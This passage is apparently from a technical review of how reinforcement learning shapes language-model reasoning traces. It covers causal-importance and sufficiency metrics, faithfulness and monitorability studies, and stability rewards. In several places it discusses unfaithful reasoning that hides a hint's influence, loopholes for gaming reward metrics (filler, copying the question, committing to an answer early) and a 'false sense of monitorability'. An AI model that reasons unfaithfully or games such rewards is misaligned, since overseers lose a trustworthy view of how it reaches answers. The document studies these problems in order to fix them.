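To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut a trace after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let y be the answer the model gave after its full trace of T tokens, and let p_k be the probability of y when the model has only the first k tokens. The score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is the average distance between these early probabilities and the final one:

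CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, y or some other answer, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability p. With base-2 logarithms, JS lies between 0 and 1.

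In this example, one model writes the complete trace about the pens ("15 × 12 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150.") and another writes the sparse one ("Take the pens given away from the total."). To keep the sum short, we cut each trace at four points instead of after every token. The probabilities below for the answer 150 are invented.

| Share of the trace kept | Complete trace: probability of 150 | Divergence | Sparse trace: probability of 150 | Divergence |
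|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.141 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Three quarters | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.215 | | 0.003 |

The model with the complete trace was unlikely to answer 150 until it had written 180. The model with the sparse trace gave its answer a 90% probability almost from the start, so its CIR is close to zero. CIR doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, because y is whatever the model answered.

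To measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the trace and add no knowledge of its own. GPT-4o-mini answers once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The sparse trace would probably get 0, because GPT-4o-mini can work out 150 from the question but has no numbers to subtract without it.

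Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, since a trace can score 1 with steps missing. A trace with errors can also score high, because the formula compares the reader's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer or the correct one. Without its final 150, the false trace reads "15 × 12 = 170. 170 − 30 =", and a reader who follows it would answer 140 both times. A high SR therefore doesn't show that a trace is right, though a low SR is good evidence that it is vague.

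### Results on 40 tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of generators for puzzles whose answers a program can check. Yu and colleagues picked tasks that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could already solve some of the time. This model followed instructions well but had not undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning. For each task, they trained it on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per answer.

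Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer on those tasks. Each score fell on fewer than half the tasks, so the outcome reward doesn't generally damage reasoning, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores, with a rank correlation between initial and final scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

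On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines crossed. But on a task that applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, its traces often shrank to a list of the operations, with no intermediate grids, even as accuracy improved. In an extreme case, at the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B produced a trace that read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

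If the reasoning contributes nothing, a model should learn just as well without it. Yu and colleagues tested this by training separate copies that had to answer immediately, with the rest of the training unchanged. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason did no better than these copies, with final accuracy 0.053 lower on average. On tasks where either score ended high, the models trained to reason were ahead by 0.18. This supports the CIR results with a test that doesn't involve cutting a trace and forcing an early answer.

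CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Accuracy gains correlated with SR gains (rank correlation 0.57), but only weakly with CIR gains (0.17, not statistically significant).

The results also improved on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn such problems without better intermediate reasoning. But in their example of a trace after training, the model gets the right answer using the wrong shape. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and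 (1.5, 1.5), multiplies half its base of 6 by its height of 1.5, and also gets 4.5. The trace is longer and more concrete than the one from before training, but the outcome reward would reinforce it despite the error.

Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. SR generally improved for the 7B version, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, produced equally uninformative traces on the few tasks where Yu and colleagues tried it.

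### Expert traces and a joint reward

GRPO can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces. Perhaps Qwen2.5-3B never wrote useful steps on the tasks where CIR and SR collapsed. To check, Yu and colleagues took eight of these tasks and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if it were teaching a student. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate between 2 and 512 of these traces, without their final answers. Training a model to imitate examples is called supervised fine-tuning. The approximate scores after reinforcement learning were:

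| Expert traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without expert traces and roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Some of this gain probably came from the traces showing the model how to solve the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't prove that better reasoning alone raised accuracy. But a handful of examples can't teach a model much about eight kinds of puzzle. They more likely taught it to write out the steps, which was enough to stop SR from collapsing.

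Yu and colleagues then tried to get the same improvement without expert traces, by adding one of the scores to the reward:

R = r_outcome + α × SR, or R = r_outcome + β × CIR

The researchers calculated CIR at ten points in each trace to save computation. A weight of 1.0 worked best for either score. CIR and SR rose, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome-only training. Rewarding one score generally raised the other, which is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the rewarded score.

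A weight of 1.0 on the SR bonus is large, because a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns the same reward (0 + 1) as a right answer with an insufficient trace (1 + 0). Accuracy may have held up because the bonus cancels out of GRPO's advantage when every trace in a group earns it. As the model earns the bonus more often, differences in reward depend more on the answer.

In three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8, accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended about level with the outcome-only model's. Yu and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the SR runs, because SR requires paid calls to the reader model throughout training. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first, neither bonus reliably improved accuracy.

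A model could earn the SR bonus simply by copying the question into its trace. If the trace says that a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pens and gives 30 away, the reader no longer needs the question. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the traces again with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question. SR− still rose with training, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

CIR has a different loophole, because filler at the start of a trace can raise it by keeping the answer uncertain for longer. If the complete trace about the pens began with an equal length of filler, and the probability of 150 stayed at 0.05 throughout the filler, CIR would rise from 0.215 to 0.46 even though the trace contained the same two sums. Longer traces tended to have higher CIR, with a correlation of 0.7 for the 1.5B model. But padding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini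 also found concrete steps and explicit calculations more often in the rewarded traces.

Some of this new working was useful. When asked to rotate a two-by-two grid by 810 degrees, the outcome-only model wrote that this is the same as 90 degrees and described a method without applying it. The model trained with SR wrote out the grid after each step and rotated it correctly. On another task, the model trained with CIR had to count the ones in the binary form of 102202527. It wrote a binary number containing eight ones but counted 16, and the correct count is 17. Neither bonus checks whether the written steps are true.

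### When skipping a step improves accuracy

A model may write out steps and then ignore them because it gets more answers right that way. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, created a task simple enough to show this happening. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token in lines such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

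The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The expression in the middle is the reasoning. In some of the training lines, Wang and colleagues replaced a number in the question or the first number of the reasoning (here 18) with a random one, but left the final answer unchanged. A model can predict the final answer by doing the subtraction in the middle or by calculating everything from the question. To find out which it does, they changed the 18 and checked whether the model's answer changed.

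When the training data contained few errors, the models used the written step, even when the data was perfectly clean and skipping the step would have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues think this is because one operation is easier to learn than two. Consistent with this, models kept using the step at higher rates of reasoning errors when the question had three operations instead of two. Once reasoning errors passed a critical rate, the models switched abruptly to skipping the step.

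In one run, errors affected 1% of the questions and 10% of the reasoning steps. The model first learned to use the written step, which gave it an accuracy of about 90%. Then, for a time, it guessed almost at random whenever the question and the reasoning disagreed. Finally it learned to ignore the reasoning, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. When the two error rates were swapped, the model kept using the written step.

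These models learned by predicting text, and Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work. Still, the same logic could explain the results on ReasoningGym. If a model often makes mistakes when it writes out a grid operation, it may get more answers right by guessing from the question. Good expert traces would make the written steps more reliable and therefore more useful.

### Faithfulness after reinforcement learning

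Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested larger models that their developers had already trained. They put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Their benchmark has 7,186 such cases in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. A model counts as faithful on a case if it meets two conditions. First, its reasoning must lead coherently to its answer, both with and without the planted argument, and it must explain any change of mind. Second, the planted argument must change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The 12 open models tested were unfaithful in 49.7% of cases overall.

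To isolate the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model from different stages. The figures are percentages of faithful cases.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

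Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. For MiMo, reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that handle both images and text.

However, the RFEval score depends on whether the planted argument changes the model's response, as well as on faithfulness. A model fails if it corrects the planted mistake without saying so, which is reasonable because its text no longer explains its answer. But under the formula, a model also fails if it openly points out the mistake and returns to its original conclusion, because neither the stance of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Outcome training rewards recovering from errors, so part of the decline could come from models getting better at resisting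 bad arguments. This can't explain the whole decline, because Han and colleagues found that most failures came from incoherent responses to the planted argument rather than from the argument having no effect. Scores were lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where they think models often make silent corrections.

### When outcome training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Other researchers have found that monitorability improves early in RLVR even though the reward doesn't include it. The rise and levelling off in Anthropic's disclosure rates was one example. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when this happens by training Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. They rewarded only success on the task, plus a small bonus for the right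 format.

They mostly used misleading hints and had another model read each trace to decide whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score combines the monitor's hits and false alarms:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches, adjusted for answers the model would have given anyway. TNR₀ is the share of traces the monitor correctly clears when there was no hint, and TNR₁ is the share it correctly clears when there was a hint but the model didn't follow it. A monitor that catches 60% of hint-driven answers and correctly clears 90% of traces in each of the other two cases scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

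Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Averaged over both models, the best early gain was 0.17 for training on instruction following, 0.15 for all the data together, 0.11 for mathematics and 0.06 for science. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest of several noisy measurements from that period. Later gains were smaller, and the mathematics score ended below its early peak. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it harder to monitor on code.

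Instruction-following data helped even when it was added late. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the other subjects for 600 steps, then on instruction following for 600 more. Compared with training on the other subjects alone, this raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model. They suggest that satisfying strict constraints helps bring a model's reasoning into line with its output. Among models without this training, however, those that followed instructions better were not reliably easier to monitor.

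RLVR usually narrows a model's output distribution, so the model repeats a smaller set of reasoning patterns with more confidence. In most of the tests, checkpoints with narrower distributions (lower entropy) were easier to monitor. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82. Both change during training, so this doesn't prove that narrowing makes a model easier to monitor.

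Results from training on problems of different difficulty give some further support. After 400 steps on mathematics, the smaller model's monitorability averaged 0.39 when it trained on easy problems, 0.36 on medium ones and 0.21 on hard ones. A model that rarely solves a problem gets little reward, so training has few successful patterns to concentrate on. Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions.

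Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although accuracy was slightly better with the longer limit. Xiong and colleagues think a tighter limit during training favours concise and informative traces. This result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because that finding concerned how long a model reasons when it answers.

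### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can become more likely to mention a hint without its answer depending more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found signs of this in their models' attention, which shows roughly how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. In the more monitorable checkpoints, the answer drew more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. They warn that such a model could give a "false sense of monitorability".

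This can't be the full explanation, because a more direct test of dependence on the reasoning gave similar results. The test changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning trace, and the Qwen3-4B checkpoints that scored well on hints also tended to follow the altered conclusion on most tasks. The link was less consistent for the smaller model.

Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had also already learned to imitate long reasoning traces, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly began with models that had not. Yu and colleagues' experiment with expert traces suggests that this preparation makes a large difference. Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in MiMo, where reinforcement learning lowered the score only after supervised fine-tuning. Their test may count better error recovery as unfaithfulness. It also compares finished models, while most of the gains in monitorability came in the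 first 300 steps. Running all these measures on the same checkpoints would show how much each explanation contributes, but no study has done this yet.

Rewarding only the right answer probably does little to improve reasoning when tasks are too easy or too hard. On many ReasoningGym puzzles, the model could learn to answer without writing anything useful, so the outcome reward didn't favor better traces. On the hard problems that Xiong and colleagues used, the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. The MATH problems fell between these extremes. Qwen2.5-3B solved 11% of them at the start, enough to earn some reward, and seems to have needed written steps to solve many more.

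## Penalties for unstable reasoning

Since the outcome reward doesn't reliably improve reasoning, some researchers add a term for stability. A program can score stability by comparing the steps of a trace with one another, or one answer with the next, without a reference solution or a human reader. There are terms for all three senses of stability: within one trace, across repeated samples, and under changes to the question.

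### Within one trace

Zhang and colleagues published StaRPO in April 2026. They wanted to penalise drift, leaps and loops, but sound logic has no formula, and paying a second language model to judge every trace would be expensive. They therefore measured the shape of the trace. They split it into K steps and represent step k by a vector h_k, the average of the model's internal activations over the tokens in that step. The trace becomes a path through a space with many dimensions, and Δh_k = h_k − h_{k−1} is the move from one step to the next. StaRPO computes two scores from this path:

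r_acf = average over k of cos(Δh_k, Δh_{k−1})

r_pe = ‖h_K − h_1‖ / (‖h_2 − h_1‖ + ‖h_3 − h_2‖ + … + ‖h_K − h_{K−1}‖)

The first score, which they call autocorrelation, is the cosine of the angle between successive moves. It is 1 when the path carries straight on, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and −1 when it reverses. The second score, path efficiency, is the distance between the first and last steps divided by the distance travelled. The total reward is

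R = r_outcome + λ_acf × r_acf + λ_pe × r_pe

Some paths in two dimensions show how the scores behave. Suppose the right answer lies at (0, 2).

| What the trace does | Path | Average cosine | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one method, gives it up, solves the problem another way | (0,0), (2,0), (0,0), (0,2) | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| Goes back and forth between two steps | (0,0), (2,0), (0,0), (2,0) | −1 | 1/3 |
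| Solves the problem directly | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) | 1 | 1 |
| Leaps from the first step to the answer | (0,0), (0,2) | none | 1 |
| Goes directly to a wrong answer | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | 1 | 1 |

The first path travels 6 units in three moves of length 2 but ends only 2 units from where it began, so its path efficiency is 2/6, or 1/3. A model that notices a mistake and starts again would produce a path like this, and would score the same as one that loops pointlessly. The leap scores 1, as does any path with only two points, if they differ, because the path is a straight line. Path efficiency can therefore penalise useful backtracking and reward skipped steps, including the leaps that Zhang and colleagues wanted to discourage.

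A direct path to a wrong answer gets the maximum on both scores, because h_K is the point where the trace ends, whether or not the answer is right. The complete and false traces about the pens both have two steps, so both have a path efficiency of 1, although the false one includes the error 15 × 12 = 170. Real activations depend on everything the model has written so far, so a repeated sentence won't return to exactly the same point, but the formulas still have no term for whether a step is true.

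Zhang and colleagues describe moderately positive cosine values as healthy and very high ones as abnormal, because a path that hardly turns may belong to a trace that repeats the same kind of step without adding anything. Yet their printed reward keeps rising until the cosine reaches 1. They mention setting abnormal ranges from the first 100 traces on each benchmark, so their code may penalise both extremes, but the printed formula omits those ranges. They also don't report the two weights.

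To check that the scores track real errors, they used Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model wrote eight steps for each puzzle, and GPT-4o-mini labelled any drift, leaps and repetition. In their example of a leap, the model got the numbers 5, 5, 5 and 9 and wrote 19 + 5 = 24. This solution is correct but leaves out the step 5 + 5 + 9 = 19.

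Zhang and colleagues then tested whether errors were more common among traces with scores in the bottom or top 15.87%. Ten of the 12 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, but a standard correction for 12 comparisons would require one below about 0.004. Only the link between very high cosines and logical leaps meets that threshold (p = 0.0011), and the reward as printed encourages those high cosines. The tests also don't measure how many of the errors the scores would detect.

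Training with StaRPO nevertheless gave good results. Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, GPQA and the 2024 AIME. Result accuracy is the share of right answers. Process accuracy is the share of traces with no detected logical error. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Training | 1.5B result | 1.5B process | 7B result | 7B process |
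|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 29.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 38.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| λ-GRPO (learns how much each token should count) | 43.0 | 41.8 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| CPPO (drops the answers with the smallest advantages) | 44.9 | 41.1 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| StaRPO | 45.3 | 44.9 | 57.7 | 57.4 |

StaRPO clearly beat plain GRPO, but its lead over CPPO in average final-answer accuracy was only 0.4 points for the small model and 0.9 for the large one. AIME has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average, so solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.8 points. Without AIME, StaRPO's lead over the best alternative rises to 1.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. The significance tests compare StaRPO only with GRPO.

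The larger gain is in process accuracy, where StaRPO led the best alternative by more than 3 points at both model sizes. Process accuracy never exceeds result accuracy in the tests, which suggests that it counts only traces that reach the right answer. If so, about 6% of the small model's right answers after GRPO came with a detected error, compared with about 1% after StaRPO. The reasoning may have become sounder, but StaRPO may also encourage skipping steps, and a trace with fewer steps has fewer places to find an error. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps the models wrote before and after training, or how they detected errors on these four benchmarks.

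Removing either score from the reward lowered both kinds of accuracy on the two benchmarks tested, and removing the cosine lowered process accuracy substantially. So the scores seemed to help, at least over a short training run in which the model had little time to learn to exploit them.

### Across repeated samples

A trace can be smooth and still be one of several different traces that the model would write for the same question. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) measures this with a score called G-Pass@k. The researchers run the model n times on a problem, draw k of its answers at random, and compute the probability that at least a share τ of them are right. With τ = 1, all k answers must be right. If the model got c of its n answers right, the probability is

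C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model solves a problem in 36 of 48 runs and k is 16. The probability that at least half of the 16 answers are right is 99.9%, but the probability that all of them are right is only 0.3%.

Real models show a similar drop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 24.0% on LiveMathBench, a mathematics benchmark, when it always chose its most probable next token. Over 48 runs with k = 16, its G-Pass score was 18.2% when half the answers had to be right, 11.3% for three quarters, and 4.5% for all of them, so the model was inconsistent on many of the problems it could solve.

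Potatmitis and colleagues measure what they call run noise, the variation between identical runs on the same benchmark. Unlike G-Pass@k, this measure does not depend on whether the answers are right. Clearer prompts and more reasoning effort did not reduce the variation. But in methods that search through partial solutions to Game of 24, replacing the model's own judgement of those partial solutions with a perfect evaluator raised the average score and reduced the variation.

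A training reward can also use consistency as evidence that an answer is right, which would remove the need for reference answers. The simplest version samples several answers and rewards the most common one. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can earn this reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The paper's method, CoVo, also takes into account the steps leading to the answer.

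CoVo samples several traces for a question and collects the different final answers. It then stops each trace after every step and measures how close the model is to each of those answers:

d(s_i, y) = −(1/|y|) × log π(y | s_i)

Here s_i is the question plus the first i steps, y is a candidate answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and π(y | s_i) is the probability that the model would write y next. A small distance means that the model finds the answer likely. If a trace gives T such states, counted from zero, its two scores are

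consistency = (number of states closest to the trace's own final answer) / T

volatility = (index of the last state closest to some other answer) / T

Suppose one trace about the pens ends in 150 and another sampled trace ends in 160. The first trace has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and the answers closest to them are 160, 150, 160, 150 and 150, in that order. Three of the five states are closest to the trace's own answer, 150, so its consistency is 0.6. The last state closest to 160 is state 2, so its volatility is 2/5, or 0.4.

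Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that on MATH and MMLU, correct traces usually approached their own answer early and stayed close to it, while incorrect ones wavered for longer. They first considered a reward that subtracts volatility from consistency, which would give this trace 0.2. To make the reward less sensitive to outliers, they instead treat each trace as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. They add the arrows of all traces with the same final answer, and the reward is the length of the sum divided by the number of traces.

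The CoVo paper states that this version responds to volatility in the same way as the subtraction. But the arrow of a single trace has a length equal to its consistency whatever its angle, so volatility has no effect on the reward if only one trace gives an answer, or if all the traces with that answer have equal volatility. Because the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian, differences between them can lower the reward by at most 12%. CoVo therefore mostly rewards consistency. It also adds a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigned low probability, to stop the samples from becoming too alike.

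CoVo uses no reference answers, but on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, it scored within one percentage point of GRPO with an outcome reward, which does use them. Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2% with CoVo and 67.4% with GRPO, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% and 51.8%. The models had scored 63.6% and 47.0% before training, so learning from their own consistency clearly helped. But training on the most common answer gave 67.8% and 51.0%, only two fewer problems solved than with CoVo for Qwen and one fewer for Llama, so looking at the intermediate steps added little, at least on this benchmark.

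CoVo also doesn't remove the loophole it was designed to address. Suppose a trace begins with "the answer is 0" and continues with filler, so that 0 is the most likely answer at every later step. With five states, only the first, which contains the question alone, might favour another answer, so the consistency is 0.8 and the volatility is 0. That consistency is better than the 0.6 for the trace that reached 150 through step-by-step reasoning. If every sample eventually answers 0, there is nothing left to compare, and training can't correct this behaviour.

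A less extreme model would gain in the same way by settling on its answer early. This conflicts with the reward used by Yu and colleagues, which includes a causal importance score that is low for such traces. The sparse trace about the pens would score low on causal importance and high on CoVo's measure. Rewarding this kind of steadiness could therefore encourage reasoning that only justifies an answer the model has already chosen.

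### When the prompt changes

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when someone adds irrelevant information to a question. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, designed it for cases where a question includes a suggested answer, such as a professor's opinion, and the model argues for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. The method records the model's reasoning and answer to the plain question, then adds the suggestion and trains the model to write the original response anyway. This is supervised fine-tuning, not a term in a reinforcement learning reward, and it needs no reference answers because it trains on the model's own responses.

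Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias on seven question-answering tasks. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind reduced biased reasoning of that kind by 86% on tasks outside the training set. It also reduced other kinds of bias by an average of 37%, so the model learned something more general than ignoring one phrase.

This training aims to stop hints from affecting the answer, rather than to make the model disclose them. If the professor's opinion no longer affects the answer, the trace has no influence to report. But when a hint still affects the answer, the training doesn't teach the model to mention it, because the target response comes from a prompt without a hint and so never mentions one.

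Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried the method on newer Google models and compared it with a version that works on the model's activations. This second version reduces the squared distance between the model's activations for the altered and plain prompts, over the tokens both prompts share at the end, rather than matching the words of the response. An earlier check suggested this could work. When they copied all the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it read the altered one, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

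Both versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's opinion. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion and, in brackets, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, both as percentages.

| Model | Before | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
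| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

The Gemma models became much steadier without losing accuracy. Gemini was already fairly resistant, so it improved less, and it lost a point or two of accuracy. Training on the model's own responses mattered for accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on responses from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

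The side effects were larger for jailbreaks, which are prompts that place a harmful request inside role play or other text to get past a model's refusals. Training on responses cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless prompts that looked harmful, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1%. Those prompts are deliberately tricky, so ordinary users would see fewer needless refusals. Training for stable reasoning could also overgeneralize, because some of what a user adds is relevant. A model that learns to disregard the professor may also disregard a user who correctly points out that 15 × 12 isn't 170.

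Irpan and colleagues also found that as training on responses made Gemma 3 4B's outputs with and without a cue more alike, its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. So a trace that stays the same when someone adds a hint doesn't show that the computation behind it stayed the same. The researchers ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off, so these results don't show whether long chains of thought would become steadier too.

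Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, disturb the model's internal state instead of the question. In their method, GC²PO, the model puts tags around each step of its reasoning. At the end of a step, the method takes the hidden state u, a vector that determines what the model would answer, and adds a little random noise to it several times. If q is the original distribution over final answers and q_m is the distribution after the m-th addition of noise, the stability score is

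S_sta = average over m of exp(−‖q − q_m‖² / τ)

The score is 1 if the noise changes nothing and falls towards 0 as the distributions move apart, at a rate set by τ. The idea is that small disturbances should change a lucky guess but not a step based on a sound principle.

Some steps avoid these penalties for bad reasons, however. When a model is choosing between two answers, a small nudge changes the probability p of one of them roughly in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same nudge moves an undecided model about 25 times as far as a confident one. Steps written while the answer is still open therefore look less stable than steps written after the model has settled on one, whether or not that answer is right.

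Wang, Zhang and colleagues recognise that empty steps can be trivially stable, and they add a second score to prevent this:

S_exp = average over m of ‖u_m‖² / ‖u‖²

where u_m is the hidden state after the noise. This score should be low if noise wipes out the information in a step. But the noise they describe has no preferred direction, and its size is a fixed fraction α of the length of u, so the average of ‖u_m‖² is (1 + α²) × ‖u‖². The score therefore comes to about 1 + α² for every step, however much or little the step contains.

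How the method adds up these scores creates another loophole. A right answer adds 1 to a trace's total, divided among its steps. Each perfectly stable step adds 0.8 × (1 + 0.9), or about 1.5, with the paper's weights. The method then averages over the trace's tokens. By these formulas, a model could gain more by splitting the same text into one more tagged step than by getting the answer right.

The models probably didn't exploit this much, because their accuracy improved. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GC²PO raised DeepScaleR-1.5B from 60.3% to 63.9%, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 62.3% for the best alternative. It raised a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for GRPO and 70.9% for the best alternative. GC²PO used only about 1.2 times as much computation as GRPO. However, these benchmarks use standard questions, and a model can score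 higher on them without becoming more consistent when someone rewords a question.

### Steady but wrong

Among models not trained for stability, the more accurate ones are often also more stable. Of the 12 models that Potatmitis and colleagues compared, Gemini 3 Flash had both the highest average score and the lowest run noise. But a method can also be stable but inaccurate. Of the ten reasoning strategies they ran with GPT-4.1 Nano, one that explores a tree of partial solutions one branch at a time had the third-lowest run noise but the lowest average score, 0.09 out of 1.

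A stability reward makes such cases more likely if stable answers are easier for a model to learn than correct ones. Suppose a model always writes the failed trace about the pens, which ends with 180 − 30 = 160, with full confidence. The trace has two steps, so its path efficiency is 1. Every sample gives the same answer, so CoVo's consistency is 1 and its volatility is 0. If the model also writes 160 when the prompt contains the professor's opinion, consistency training has nothing to correct. A little noise barely changes such a confident answer, so GC²PO's stability score is also close to 1. Only G-Pass@k gives the model zero, because it counts correct answers.

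Consistency training can even spread the mistake. If the model wrongly answers 160 to the plain question but would have reached the correct answer, 150, after a useful remark from the user, the training teaches it to answer 160 in both cases. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and for jailbreaks they kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request. Doing the same for reasoning would mean keeping only questions the model answers correctly, and identifying those requires reference answers, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

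StaRPO and GC²PO keep the outcome reward, which should favour right answers whenever a group contains both right and wrong ones. But on a question that the model always gets wrong, the stability scores alone determine which traces GRPO reinforces, whatever weights the scores are given. If one trace goes straight to the wrong answer, 160, and another goes back to check its subtraction but still ends with 160, StaRPO's path efficiency favours the first, even though the second was closer to finding the mistake.

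## Compressed reasoning and the objectives that counter it

Long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting, so developers often train models to write less. The outcome reward doesn't encourage shorter responses because, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes, it is the same for a right answer after 50 tokens as for one after 2,000. Developers usually add a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long responses. This can remove repetition, but it can also lead to compressed reasoning.

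### Length penalties

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a simple version. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns

R = 1 − α × σ((L − mean) / std)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the right answers to the same question. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing answers to the same question avoids penalising answers to hard problems for needing more text than answers to easy ones. A right answer of any length always earns more than a wrong one.

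Suppose a model answers the question about the pens correctly three times. The sparse trace is 10 tokens long, the complete trace is 20, and a third trace, which includes both sums and a check by a different method, is 60. With α = 0.2, the rewards are 0.94, 0.92 and 0.84, so the sparse trace, which shows no working, gets the highest reward.

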